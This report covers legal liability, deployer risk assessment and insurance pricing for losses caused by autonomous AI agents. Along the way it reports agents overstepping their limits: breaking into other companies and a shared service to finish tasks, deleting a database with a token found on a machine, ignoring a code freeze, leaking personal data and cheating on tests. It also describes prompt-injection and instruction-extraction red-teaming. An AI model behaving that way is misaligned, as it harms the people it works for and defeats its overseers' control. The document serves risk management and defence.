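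Civil law offers more routes to liability. A victim could sue for negligence, arguing that a company that trains agents to attack software must contain them properly. If staff had already seen warning signs, that would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The victim would still have to show damage that the law compensates, and the cost of investigating a break-in may not qualify because it may count as purely financial loss. Regulators may also act under consumer protection laws, some of which do not require intent. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

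### How unclear the law is

Commentators disagree about how clear it is who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes responsibility for harm to consumers as "wide open", and Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds no clear answer for intrusions. Shumaker disagrees, saying that the business "is accountable" for what its agent does.

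Shumaker is largely right about a deployer's liability to its own customers. Contract law, the rules on electronic contracts and the reasoning in *Moffatt* all support holding the deployer responsible, and no decision described here excused a company because its AI had acted independently. A firm that delays controls until the law becomes clearer takes a considerable risk. Stan's doubts are better founded when the victim is a stranger, who may have no contract with the company, or when nobody ordered the intrusion, in which case the company may have lacked intent.

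In the $2 million case, much of the uncertainty is about how the deployer, the builder and the developer share the loss. Their contract is fairly clear on this, but many deployers may not like the result. Even when the law is clear, the loss can fall on a company that cannot afford it or had little power to prevent it.

Few disputes have tested these rules. *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* (Hughes, December 2, 2026) quotes Dru Corfield, a lawyer at SDV Fenchurch, who had not yet seen an insurance coverage dispute of this kind at the firm. Companies may settle claims privately or send them to confidential arbitration, so losses could occur without leading to a court judgment.

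### Proposed remedies

One remedy would make deployers pay for harm caused by their agents' mistakes even when the deployers took reasonable care, much as employers pay for harm caused by their employees' negligence. The deployer chooses the agent's task, grants its permissions and keeps the savings from using it. Deployers can often prevent a loss at little expense, for example by keeping a separate backup, and victims usually know who the deployer is. At present, someone harmed by a business's mistake can have a weaker claim if an agent made the mistake instead of an employee, and the rule would remove that difference.

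Deployers can reasonably object that they cannot inspect or repair the model. Suppose a fault in one model gives each of 100 deployers a 1% chance a year of losing $2 million. Their combined expected loss is $2 million a year, so the developer should remove the fault if it can do so for $500,000. But each deployer's expected loss is only $20,000 a year, so no single deployer would pay more than about that for the repair. Unless the deployers organise or threaten to switch suppliers, the developer may have too little reason to act.

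Strict liability for developers would give them that reason. They know most about how the model behaves, and one correction can protect every customer.

But a developer does not choose which databases an agent can delete. Xu and colleagues point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. A developer liable for both would have to restrict risky uses, charge customers according to their risk, or raise its price for everyone. Xu and colleagues simulated insurance and found that a single price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 for each monitored task, while some financial users received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. The dollar figures come from an invented portfolio, but a single price would be unfair to real low-risk customers in the same way. Strict liability is easier to defend if it covers faults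 in the model itself and leaves the deployer responsible for excessive permissions. Courts would then have to separate the two, which is difficult when an agent uses a password that somebody carelessly left where it could find it.

Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that the responsible company can't pay. A $2 million claim is worth little against a firm with $100,000 in the bank. Most countries already require drivers to insure against injuring others, and a similar rule could require anyone deploying high-risk agents to carry enough insurance to cover the harm those agents might cause. Insurers could also refuse to cover firms without basic controls.

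Compulsory liability insurance would pay only when somebody is liable. If a deployer took enough care to avoid liability for negligence, its insurer would owe nothing, so the requirement works best alongside stricter liability. Car insurers have decades of accident records, but Xu and colleagues note that no comparable claims histories exist for agents. They argue that insurers can price an agent in a defined role with limited permissions, but not an unrestricted general-purpose agent. If the law required cover that no insurer would sell, it would effectively ban the agents it applied to. Legislators could avoid this by first requiring insurance for a few well-defined uses, such as making payments, and by having the state cover the most extreme losses.

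The most unusual proposal is to require agents to post a stake before starting work. An agent would lock up money in a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases or seizes the money when preset conditions are met. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal of this kind by Hu and Chen. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents without money could stake their reputation, a public score based on past work, and lose it if they default. Stakes could suit very small transactions between agents in different countries, where a lawsuit would cost far more than the loss and the victim may not know who runs the other agent.

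Backing an agent's work with a stake or a reputation works badly for large losses. A stake that covered the engineering company's records would tie up $2 million. If capital costs 8% a year, that is $160,000 a year, nearly three times the agent's annual fee. The risk of losing a reputation might deter bad work, but it would not pay to recreate the records, and the agent's owner might be able to start again with a new reputation. Software can confirm that a payment arrived, but a person must still judge whether the client authorised a deletion and what the missing records were worth. A person or company would also have to provide the stake, since an agent cannot legally own money.

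## How firms assess an agent before and after deployment

A deployer usually pays first when its agent causes a loss, so it has good reason to work out beforehand what the agent could do and how much that would cost. The firm lists the agents it uses, records what each can access, scores their possible actions, tests the system, adds approval gates, keeps a log and repeats the assessment when something important changes. Firms already vet new payment systems and suppliers in much the same way. Agents are harder to assess because their worst errors are too rare for a single firm to measure.

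### Listing the agents and what they can reach

A firm may not know how many agents it has. A programmer can start one on a laptop, a supplier can add one to software the firm already rents, and an employee can connect a personal agent to a work email account. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, calls this "agent sprawl" and recommends a central register of agents.

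Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it. If an agent uses a clerk's login, nobody can later tell the clerk's refunds from the agent's. Existing login systems don't work well for agents that serve several people with different permissions or start other agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on this. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

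The register then needs to list everything the agent can read, change or send. A shop's refund agent, for example, reads orders, policy documents and strangers' emails, and it can send messages and make payments. IMDA suggests tracing how untrusted material could move through such a system. In this case, the shop would trace the path from a stranger's email to the payment tool, which a thief would use for prompt injection.

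The entry should include access that nobody meant to give the agent. For example, the agent at PocketOS used a token it found on a developer's machine. A firm should look for stored passwords on any machine where an agent runs, before the agent can find them.

IMDA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The drug company MSD, a case study in IMDA's framework, also confines agents that come with rented software to the supplier's own system unless MSD decides otherwise.

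### Scoring the actions

The firm next scores each action by how likely it is to go wrong, how bad the result would be and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA lists factors that affect likelihood, including the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and whether an outside company runs the agent. It also lists factors that affect impact, including access to sensitive data and how much error the business can tolerate. Access to outside systems is in both lists because it exposes the agent to attackers and lets its mistakes reach more people.

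Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on its effects outside the software as well as on whether the software can undo it. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to a customer, and a mistaken order may already have created a contract.

Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, used this method before it put an agent on its own IT help desk. It scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

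| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person who asked confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

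The first tier looks optimistic for password resets. An engineer can cancel a wrongly granted reset in a minute, but a thief who tricked the agent into granting it may have copied the company's files by then. Asking the requester to confirm would not stop the thief, who is the requester. A firm should therefore score each action for the harm an attacker could do with it, as well as the harm an honest mistake could cause.

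For some work, it makes sense to give an agent no power to act. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the source of a client's wealth, but staff check the figures and make the decisions.

### Calculating the expected loss

A score of "high" or "low" does not tell a firm how much to spend on a control. For that it needs the expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of loss multiplied by its size, all added together:

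expected loss per month = n × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …)

Here n is the number of tool calls a month, p is the chance that one call causes a particular kind of loss, and L is the cost of that loss. Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 tool calls a month and can cause two kinds of loss.

| Error | Chance per call | Expected number a month | Cost of each | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 0.2% | 20 | $150 | $3,000 |
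| Destructive error, such as deleting the customer database | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $2 million | $200,000 |

The shop would see a wrong refund almost every working day and might spend all its effort preventing them, although they make up only 1.5% of the expected loss.

An approval gate that catches 80% of the destructive errors reduces the expected monthly loss from them from $200,000 to $40,000. If 0.8% of the agent's 10,000 monthly calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a reviewer has 80 to check each month. At five minutes per call and a wage of $30 an hour, the reviews cost $200 a month.

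The 80% is the share of destructive calls that the gate stops and the reviewer then refuses. If the gate stops 90% of them, the reviewer has to refuse 89% of those to reach 80%. If approval fatigue cuts the reviewer's rate to 50%, the gate and reviewer together block only 45% of destructive calls, and the gate is worth $90,000.

Reducing the size of the loss can help even more. If a separate backup cut the cost of a destructive error from $2 million to $50,000, the expected loss would fall to $5,000 a month without anyone having to stay alert. The gate and the backup together would reduce it to $1,000 a month.

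### How uncertain the small probability is

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and a real firm would have trouble replacing it with a measured one. At that rate, the chance of getting through a year of 120,000 calls without a destructive error is

(1 − 0.00001)^120,000 ≈ 30%

Nearly one shop in three would therefore have a clean first year and might conclude that its agent was safe.

Testing gives only limited assurance that an agent will rarely make destructive errors. If an agent makes N independent calls without one, its true error rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 such calls, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean an expected loss of $6 million a month. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 such calls, or two and a half years of the agent's normal work, and it would probably be using a different model by then.

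Seeing one failure also leaves the error rate uncertain. One destructive error in 100,000 calls is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $5,000 to $1.1 million a month.

The shop can still decide whether to use the gate. At $200 a month, the gate pays for itself if destructive errors occur more often than once in 80 million calls, and few people would bet that an agent with access to a live database makes them less often. The exact probability matters more when the shop decides how much money to hold in reserve, or whether to run the agent at all. Even then, the average loss can mislead, because a shop with $500,000 in the bank cannot survive a single $2 million loss, however rare.

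### Testing the agent

A better way to study rare errors is to create the situations that lead to them. The probability of a destructive error can be split into two parts:

p = share of calls that meet a hazard × chance of a destructive error when they do

If one call in 1,000 meets an obstacle such as a rejected password, and the agent responds destructively 1% of the time, the rate of destructive responses is again 1 in 100,000 calls. The shop can reproduce that obstacle several hundred times in a copy of its system and see what the agent does. It still has to estimate how often the obstacle occurs in real work, and it will miss hazards that nobody thought of.

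IMDA recommends testing whether the agent finishes the task, follows company policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. It advises running the same test repeatedly with small variations, because an agent may respond to the same request differently each time. Agents that work together also need testing together.

Two of its case studies show what such tests involve. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, leaked information between departments. Its testers logged in to seven accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about information that each account was not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

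Google and the Singapore government tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning sometimes contained the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had. In another test, instructions planted by a malicious chatbot made the agent visit arbitrary web addresses in some runs.

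A buyer cannot assume that the seller has tested an agent for safety or published the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it covered.

### Placing gates and keeping a log

A firm can use the scores to decide when an agent needs human approval. IMDA recommends requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves oddly, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For high-risk actions, the firm can make reviewers write down a reason before they approve or reject the action.

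Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, limits how often it interrupts users to ask for permission. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, the software can ask again. However, a user who carelessly approves a command early on may leave it approved for the whole project.

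An approval gate should block the action when the approver is unreachable. Before launch, the firm should try some forbidden actions to confirm that the gate works.

The log should record each tool call, its inputs and result, the model version and the name of anyone who approved the call. It should be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Software can then raise an alert if, for example, an agent keeps retrying a failed call or tries to open a system outside its assigned work. IMDA suggests that minor alerts wait for a scheduled review, and that the agent be stopped after a serious one until a person has reviewed it.

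EY's *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026) separates preventative controls, which limit what an agent can do, from detective controls, which monitor what it does. EY sells services for both. Prevention matters far more for fast, irreversible actions, since a log would have recorded PocketOS's nine-second deletion but not prevented it. Over time, though, logs give the firm its own figures for the expected-loss formula.

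### Treating the agent as a possible insider

Herrera (2026) reports in *Apple warns rogue AI agents could cause ‘unintended’ consequences for its business* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, urges companies to treat agents as possible insider risks and to keep their security controls separate from the model. An insider risk is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who might misuse it. To manage this risk, firms limit what each person can open, require two people for large payments, keep records and cancel access when someone leaves, rather than asking staff to promise good behaviour.

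Firms can also place controls outside the model. A $100 refund limit in the payment system applies whatever the model writes. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model may misread it, forget it or reason its way around it. Replit's agent, for example, ignored a code freeze that was only an instruction.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong and another of IMDA's case studies, applies this idea to its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Separate secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits. It also stores the salaries and bank details, so the agent has no access to them and cannot leak them.

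The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give similar advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, as Terrill explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. After the break-in at Hugging Face, expecting this behaviour is reasonable for capable agents on long tasks.

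The comparison with employees has limits. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may deter an employee from misconduct, but an agent faces neither. A flaw in a model also affects every copy of it at once, unlike one clerk's dishonesty. But a firm can record everything an agent does and test it on its tasks many times before deployment, which employees would not accept.

Outside controls also can't establish whether an action is right. If Terminal 3's payroll were $1 million and the limit left a 5% margin, the agent could overpay by $40,000 without triggering it. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in such controls. Herrera reports that it recently announced tools to monitor agents, cut their permissions and stop them. But a firm can control an agent from outside with an ordinary spending limit and a restricted account, and should probably do that before paying for anything more elaborate.

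### When to assess the agent again

An assessment applies only to the model and tools that were tested. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, so a new model can change an agent's behaviour a great deal even if the deployer changes nothing else. The next change may not be an improvement. A deployer should ask its supplier for notice of model changes, or for the right to stay on a version it has tested.

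IMDA lists several other triggers for a review, including new tools, a new business use, worse performance and new legal requirements. It recommends matching the depth of the review to the change. A reworded instruction may need only a quick check, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full review.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, whether or not they harm anyone. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. By this definition, OpenAI's agents had caused a control incident by late June, when they took over a shared service, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. After a control incident, the guidance calls for checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The definition excludes actions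 caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them, so a firm has to count those separately.

Starting with a small deployment makes each review easier. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, made two coding agents available only to its own staff. Staff could use the agents only on low-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools. GovTech used this first phase to build central logging and test its safeguards. It is now extending access to other agencies, and later to contractors.

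### What the main frameworks require

The published frameworks address different parts of assessing an agent. Some describe how a firm should manage AI in general, some list threats, and others cover individual agents.

NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework dates from 2023, before firms used agents widely. NIST has no finished standard for agents yet, and its newer work on them is spread over several documents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to produce voluntary guidelines and support industry-led standards. NIST also proposes to cover single agents and groups of agents in its control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft list of attacks on agents and their remedies, which is open for comment until December 18.

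ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for a firm's "AI management system". The firm must have a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. The standard applies to any AI and sets no limits for agents. A certificate shows that the firm has a process for managing AI, but it is little evidence that a particular agent works correctly, such as whether an agent that issues refunds pays the right people.

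In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software weaknesses, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which uses real incidents to introduce ten risks specific to agents. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, stolen privileges, poisoned memory, failures that spread from one system to the next, and persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. The security company Aikido highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. The list is a good source of test cases, but a shop cannot use it to work out which of the ten risks would cost it most.

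IMDA's framework is the most useful of these for a deployer because it covers everything from choosing a task to training the staff who use the agent. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 20, 2026, was updated on June 5, and draws on comments from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary and leaves each firm to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate.

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, applies to the agent itself. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and accountability. A certified agent must pass new technical tests at least once a quarter, which suits a technology that changes every few months. The company also insures agents, so it gains if more firms want the certificate.

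| Framework | What it examines | Specific to agents | Outside certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | How an organisation manages AI risk | No, though newer documents are | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm's management system | No | Yes |
| OWASP's list, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Ten kinds of threat | Yes | No |
| Singapore's framework, by IMDA | The deployment, from planning to daily use | Yes | No |
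| AIUC-1 | The agent and the controls around it | Yes | Yes |

On May 1, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies advise firms not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise firms to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish, an AI company. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre separately urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

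The frameworks all include restricted access, monitoring and human responsibility. They differ mainly in whether anyone checks that a firm complies, and whether that check covers the firm's paperwork or the agent's behaviour. A small firm could follow IMDA's steps and take test cases from OWASP's list without paying for a certificate. A company that sells agents to banks will probably need a certificate, because its customers can't inspect every supplier themselves.

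### How many firms do this

Only one business in five reports a mature model for governing autonomous agents, according to a Deloitte survey that Trout and colleagues cite. The consultancy surveyed more than 3,000 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in the late summer of 2025 for its annual report on AI in business. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits from a finding that most firms need it. But the leaders rated their own companies, which usually makes answers too favourable. "Mature" is also a matter of opinion, and the number of firms using agents has grown since the survey.

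Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between this figure and a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Lloyd's question was about AI in general and the other was about autonomous agents. A firm that uses only a chatbot may manage it adequately without any model for governing agents.

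Some firms respond to the risk by adopting AI more slowly. In another survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately done so because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. This also reduces losses, but the firms forgo whatever the agents would have saved.

### Whether assessments reduce incidents

Reasonable evidence supports some individual controls. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, found that appointing a safety lead generally made teams of agents safer. It is harder to tell whether a full assessment reduces incidents in a working business. IMDA's case studies come from the companies themselves and mostly describe what they did. Dayos reports that its help-desk agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate from before or after it introduced the tiers.

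Evidence from ordinary computer security is encouraging. The British government reports that organisations with its Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. Firms that seek the certificate may be more careful anyway, so the scheme itself probably reduces claims by less than that. Its controls are also older and better understood than those for agents.

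A single firm could not tell from its own records whether an assessment reduced errors. In the example of the 10,000 monthly calls, the shop expects 1.2 destructive errors a year. If an assessment halved that to 0.6, the chance of a year without one would rise only from 30% to 55%, so one such year would be almost no evidence that the assessment worked. Across 100 such firms, the annual total would fall from about 120 errors to 60, which would be easy to detect. Researchers would also need to know how careful the firms were beforehand, and the firms would have to share records of mistakes that most prefer to keep private.

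## How insurers cover and price losses from agents

Even a firm that deploys agents carefully can face a loss it cannot afford. Insurers cover such losses by collecting premiums from many firms and paying the few that suffer one. Losses from agents are harder to insure because insurers wrote most business policies with human mistakes and outside attackers in mind, nobody has long records of the losses agents cause, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of firms at once.

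### Where existing policies fall short

A business usually buys several policies, each covering a different kind of loss. Trout and colleagues find that insurers' exposure to losses from agents is concentrated in four types of policy.

| Policy | What it usually covers | An agent loss it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, ransomware, outages and the cost of recovery | An agent pays the wrong person with access the firm gave it |
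| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims over mistakes in a firm's technology or services | The firm's own lost data, if no customer makes a claim |
| Commercial general liability | Claims over injury and physical damage | A customer's purely financial loss |
| Directors and officers | Claims that managers ran the company badly or misled investors | Any loss for which nobody blames the managers |

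Most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack on a server, so they may not cover losses caused by agents, even though cyber insurance seems the natural type of cover for them. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent instead exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no hacker, and there may have been no unauthorised access at the outset.

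Whether a cyber policy would cover the PocketOS deletion could depend heavily on its wording. The company's main loss was disruption, and business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim. An insurer could argue that the loss isn't covered because no intruder was involved. PocketOS could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use the access token it found. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, which would avoid this dispute.

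A single incident can also raise different insurance questions for each company involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face suffered something close to an ordinary intrusion with stolen credentials. Its insurer would mainly have to decide whether software acting without orders counts as an attacker. OpenAI would need cover for harm to others that nobody at the company intended. *When AI goes off-script*, an analysis of the incident by the law firm Browne Jacobson, finds that cyber policies have broadly kept pace with attacks in which people use AI as a tool. According to the analysis, insurers face a different problem when an agent breaks in because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

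### Silent coverage, exclusions and affirmative coverage

An insurance policy can treat losses from AI in three ways. Under silent coverage, the policy doesn't mention AI, but it may cover an agent's mistake because nothing excludes it. An exclusion means the insurer will not pay for certain AI losses. Under affirmative coverage, the policy explicitly covers AI losses, and the insurer charges for this.

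The IT firm whose agent destroyed a client's records could be in any of these positions. With silent coverage, it might receive the full $2 million or spend two years arguing about what its policy means. With an exclusion, it would pay the whole sum itself. If it had affirmative coverage with a $50,000 deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays first) and a $500,000 limit, the insurer would pay

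min($2,000,000 − $50,000, $500,000) = $500,000

and the firm would still have to find $1.5 million.

Silent coverage leaves the customer unsure of being paid and the insurer with a risk it hasn't charged for. The insurer also can't learn from its losses, because AI claims are scattered among departments that don't record them as AI claims.

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it fell under policies that do not mention AI. The figure is hard to check because insurers do not track this exposure, and it comes from people with a stake in the subject. The lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures agents. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon, and two more work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need insurance themselves. According to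 PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. The exact share is doubtful, but silent exposure is common because most business policies still do not mention AI.

AI exclusions are becoming more common in insurance policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced a form that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. It defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition includes both a program that drafts advertisements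 and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do far more damage.

Several large insurers, including AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to set similar limits on what they pay for AI claims, according to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms insurers have filed. They consider exclusions a healthy correction, because an insurer that keeps paying for risks it never priced may have to abandon the whole line of business. But an exclusion leaves the deployer with the loss, and the insurer learns nothing about how to price it.

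Few insurance policies explicitly cover losses from AI yet. Some insurers add a clause to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI than for other losses. CFC, for example, is adding AI wording to its cyber and professional liability policies, according to Insurance Business. Others sell separate policies. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover specific failures, such as a model that performs worse than promised, gives false information or infringes a copyright.

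The separate policies pay up to $50 million. That is enough for a shop, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest users will need 10 or 100 times as much. Model developers also have trouble getting enough coverage. Econofact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance to cover the lawsuits it might face, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

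### How insurers were revising their wording in August 2026

Claims Journal reported on August 28 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies. Most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, and few were adding exclusions to cyber policies. In general liability, by contrast, insurers started by adding exclusions. A cyber policy that excluded AI would be difficult to sell because its purpose is to protect against computer trouble.

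The three companies had different emphases:

- MSIG's head of cyber for North America, Ryan Kratz, expects insurers to keep reviewing their wording as AI learns to find flaws and carry out attacks by itself.
- Beazley reported that customers want AI risks included in their broad cyber policies, and that it is developing new coverage as new risks emerge.
- QBE has been improving its protection for particular AI risks, and it continues to pay under a cyber policy when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

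Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply to events in which a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The second would matter most to an ordinary deployer. For example, a shop's agent could approve a $50,000 refund that it should have refused, without any computer failure or break-in.

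QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, describes AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Chubb's *Risk Management* likewise calls AI a multiplier of existing dangers. Trout and colleagues disagree. They point out that a thief can fool one employee, but a faulty update can affect many AI agents at once. Four QBE employees are among their co-authors, though the paper states that listed authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

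QBE is largely right about the kinds of harm. Agents cause thefts, outages and lawsuits, which insurers already know how to value, and Trout and colleagues themselves recommend estimating losses from the cost of similar incidents that didn't involve AI. Past claims are much less useful for estimating how often agents will cause such harm, or how many customers will suffer it at once. Chubb's analysis uses claims up to December 2025, before the agent break-ins of 2026, so it cannot settle the matter.

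### The claims insurers expect

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that had gone out of control. A Chinese summary, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), adds that insurers and their lawyers were studying whether they would have to pay if incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in led to lawsuits. Insurance executives also thought that people might sue the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, over what their models did. Those claims could fall under directors and officers policies, so an insurer that reviewed only the wording of its cyber policies would miss them.

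Claims of that size would not threaten the industry. Munich Re estimates that customers worldwide spent nearly $15 billion on cyber insurance in 2025, so a hundred claims of $5 million each would equal about 3% of that year's premiums. Swift (2026) reports in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing products will probably absorb a few large AI losses before insurers treat AI as a separate class.

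Pricing may change sooner. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that, as human safeguards become less effective, transactions by autonomous agents could require different underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price).

### Building a premium from tests and usage

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work well for agents, because their abilities change within months and a table of past losses would describe systems that firms no longer use. They propose a formula that relies more on tests of the customer's current agent:

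premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The next three terms raise or lower the price. The paper gives no values for them, so the figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Figure for a shop's agent | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $20,000 for an average claim | |
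| Probability | One claim per 200,000 tool calls | |
| Exposure | 120,000 tool calls a year | $12,000 |
| System | 0.8, for good safeguards | $9,600 |
| Sector | 1.0, for retail | $9,600 |
| Accumulation | 1.25, for losses that many customers share | $12,000 |
| Profit margin | 10% | $13,333 |

A bank with the same agent and a sector factor of 2 would pay $26,667, because a mistake at a bank can lead to fines and lawsuits as well as the original loss.

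Insurers estimate the severity of losses partly from records of past incidents, including human mistakes. An employee's bad financial advice, for example, costs roughly as much as an agent's would. To estimate the worst case, insurers also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave. If the testers cannot get the agent to release customer data after sustained attempts, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses.

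To estimate the probability of failure, testers run the agent on realistic work and count its errors. Unlike an industry average, this can show a difference in risk between two customers who use the same model but have set it up differently. Like a deployer's own tests, it measures very rare errors poorly. An insurer can also pool records from many customers, but these help only to the extent that the customers' agents are similar.

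Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's revenue or size. Trout and colleagues prefer to count the requests an agent sends to its model, much as some car insurers charge by distance driven. A large firm that uses one agent to summarise documents would then stop subsidising a smaller firm that runs hundreds. The model provider already has these counts and could pass them to the insurer, but customers may be reluctant to agree because the records can reveal a good deal about their business.

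The system term accounts for the agent's design and safeguards. Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for a design that strictly separates untrusted text from the agent's commands than for a filter that tries to spot attacks. They cite nuclear insurers, who vary premiums by up to about 40% based on the results of safety inspections, and cyber insurers, who give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

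The formula is only a sketch. Good safeguards already lower the failure rate in the tests, so an insurer that also gives a discount for them may count the same benefit twice. The formula also leaves out the insurer's own costs, and hands-on testing is expensive. If those costs took another 20% of the premium, the shop would pay $12,000 / 0.7, or $17,143.

Nuclear power gives some reason to think insurers can price a risk without much loss history. Insurers estimated early on that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. The insurers had engineers inspect the plants, which supports the case for testing agents directly. But reactor designs change over decades, whereas an agent's test results may be out of date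 before its one-year policy ends. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests often, for example every quarter.

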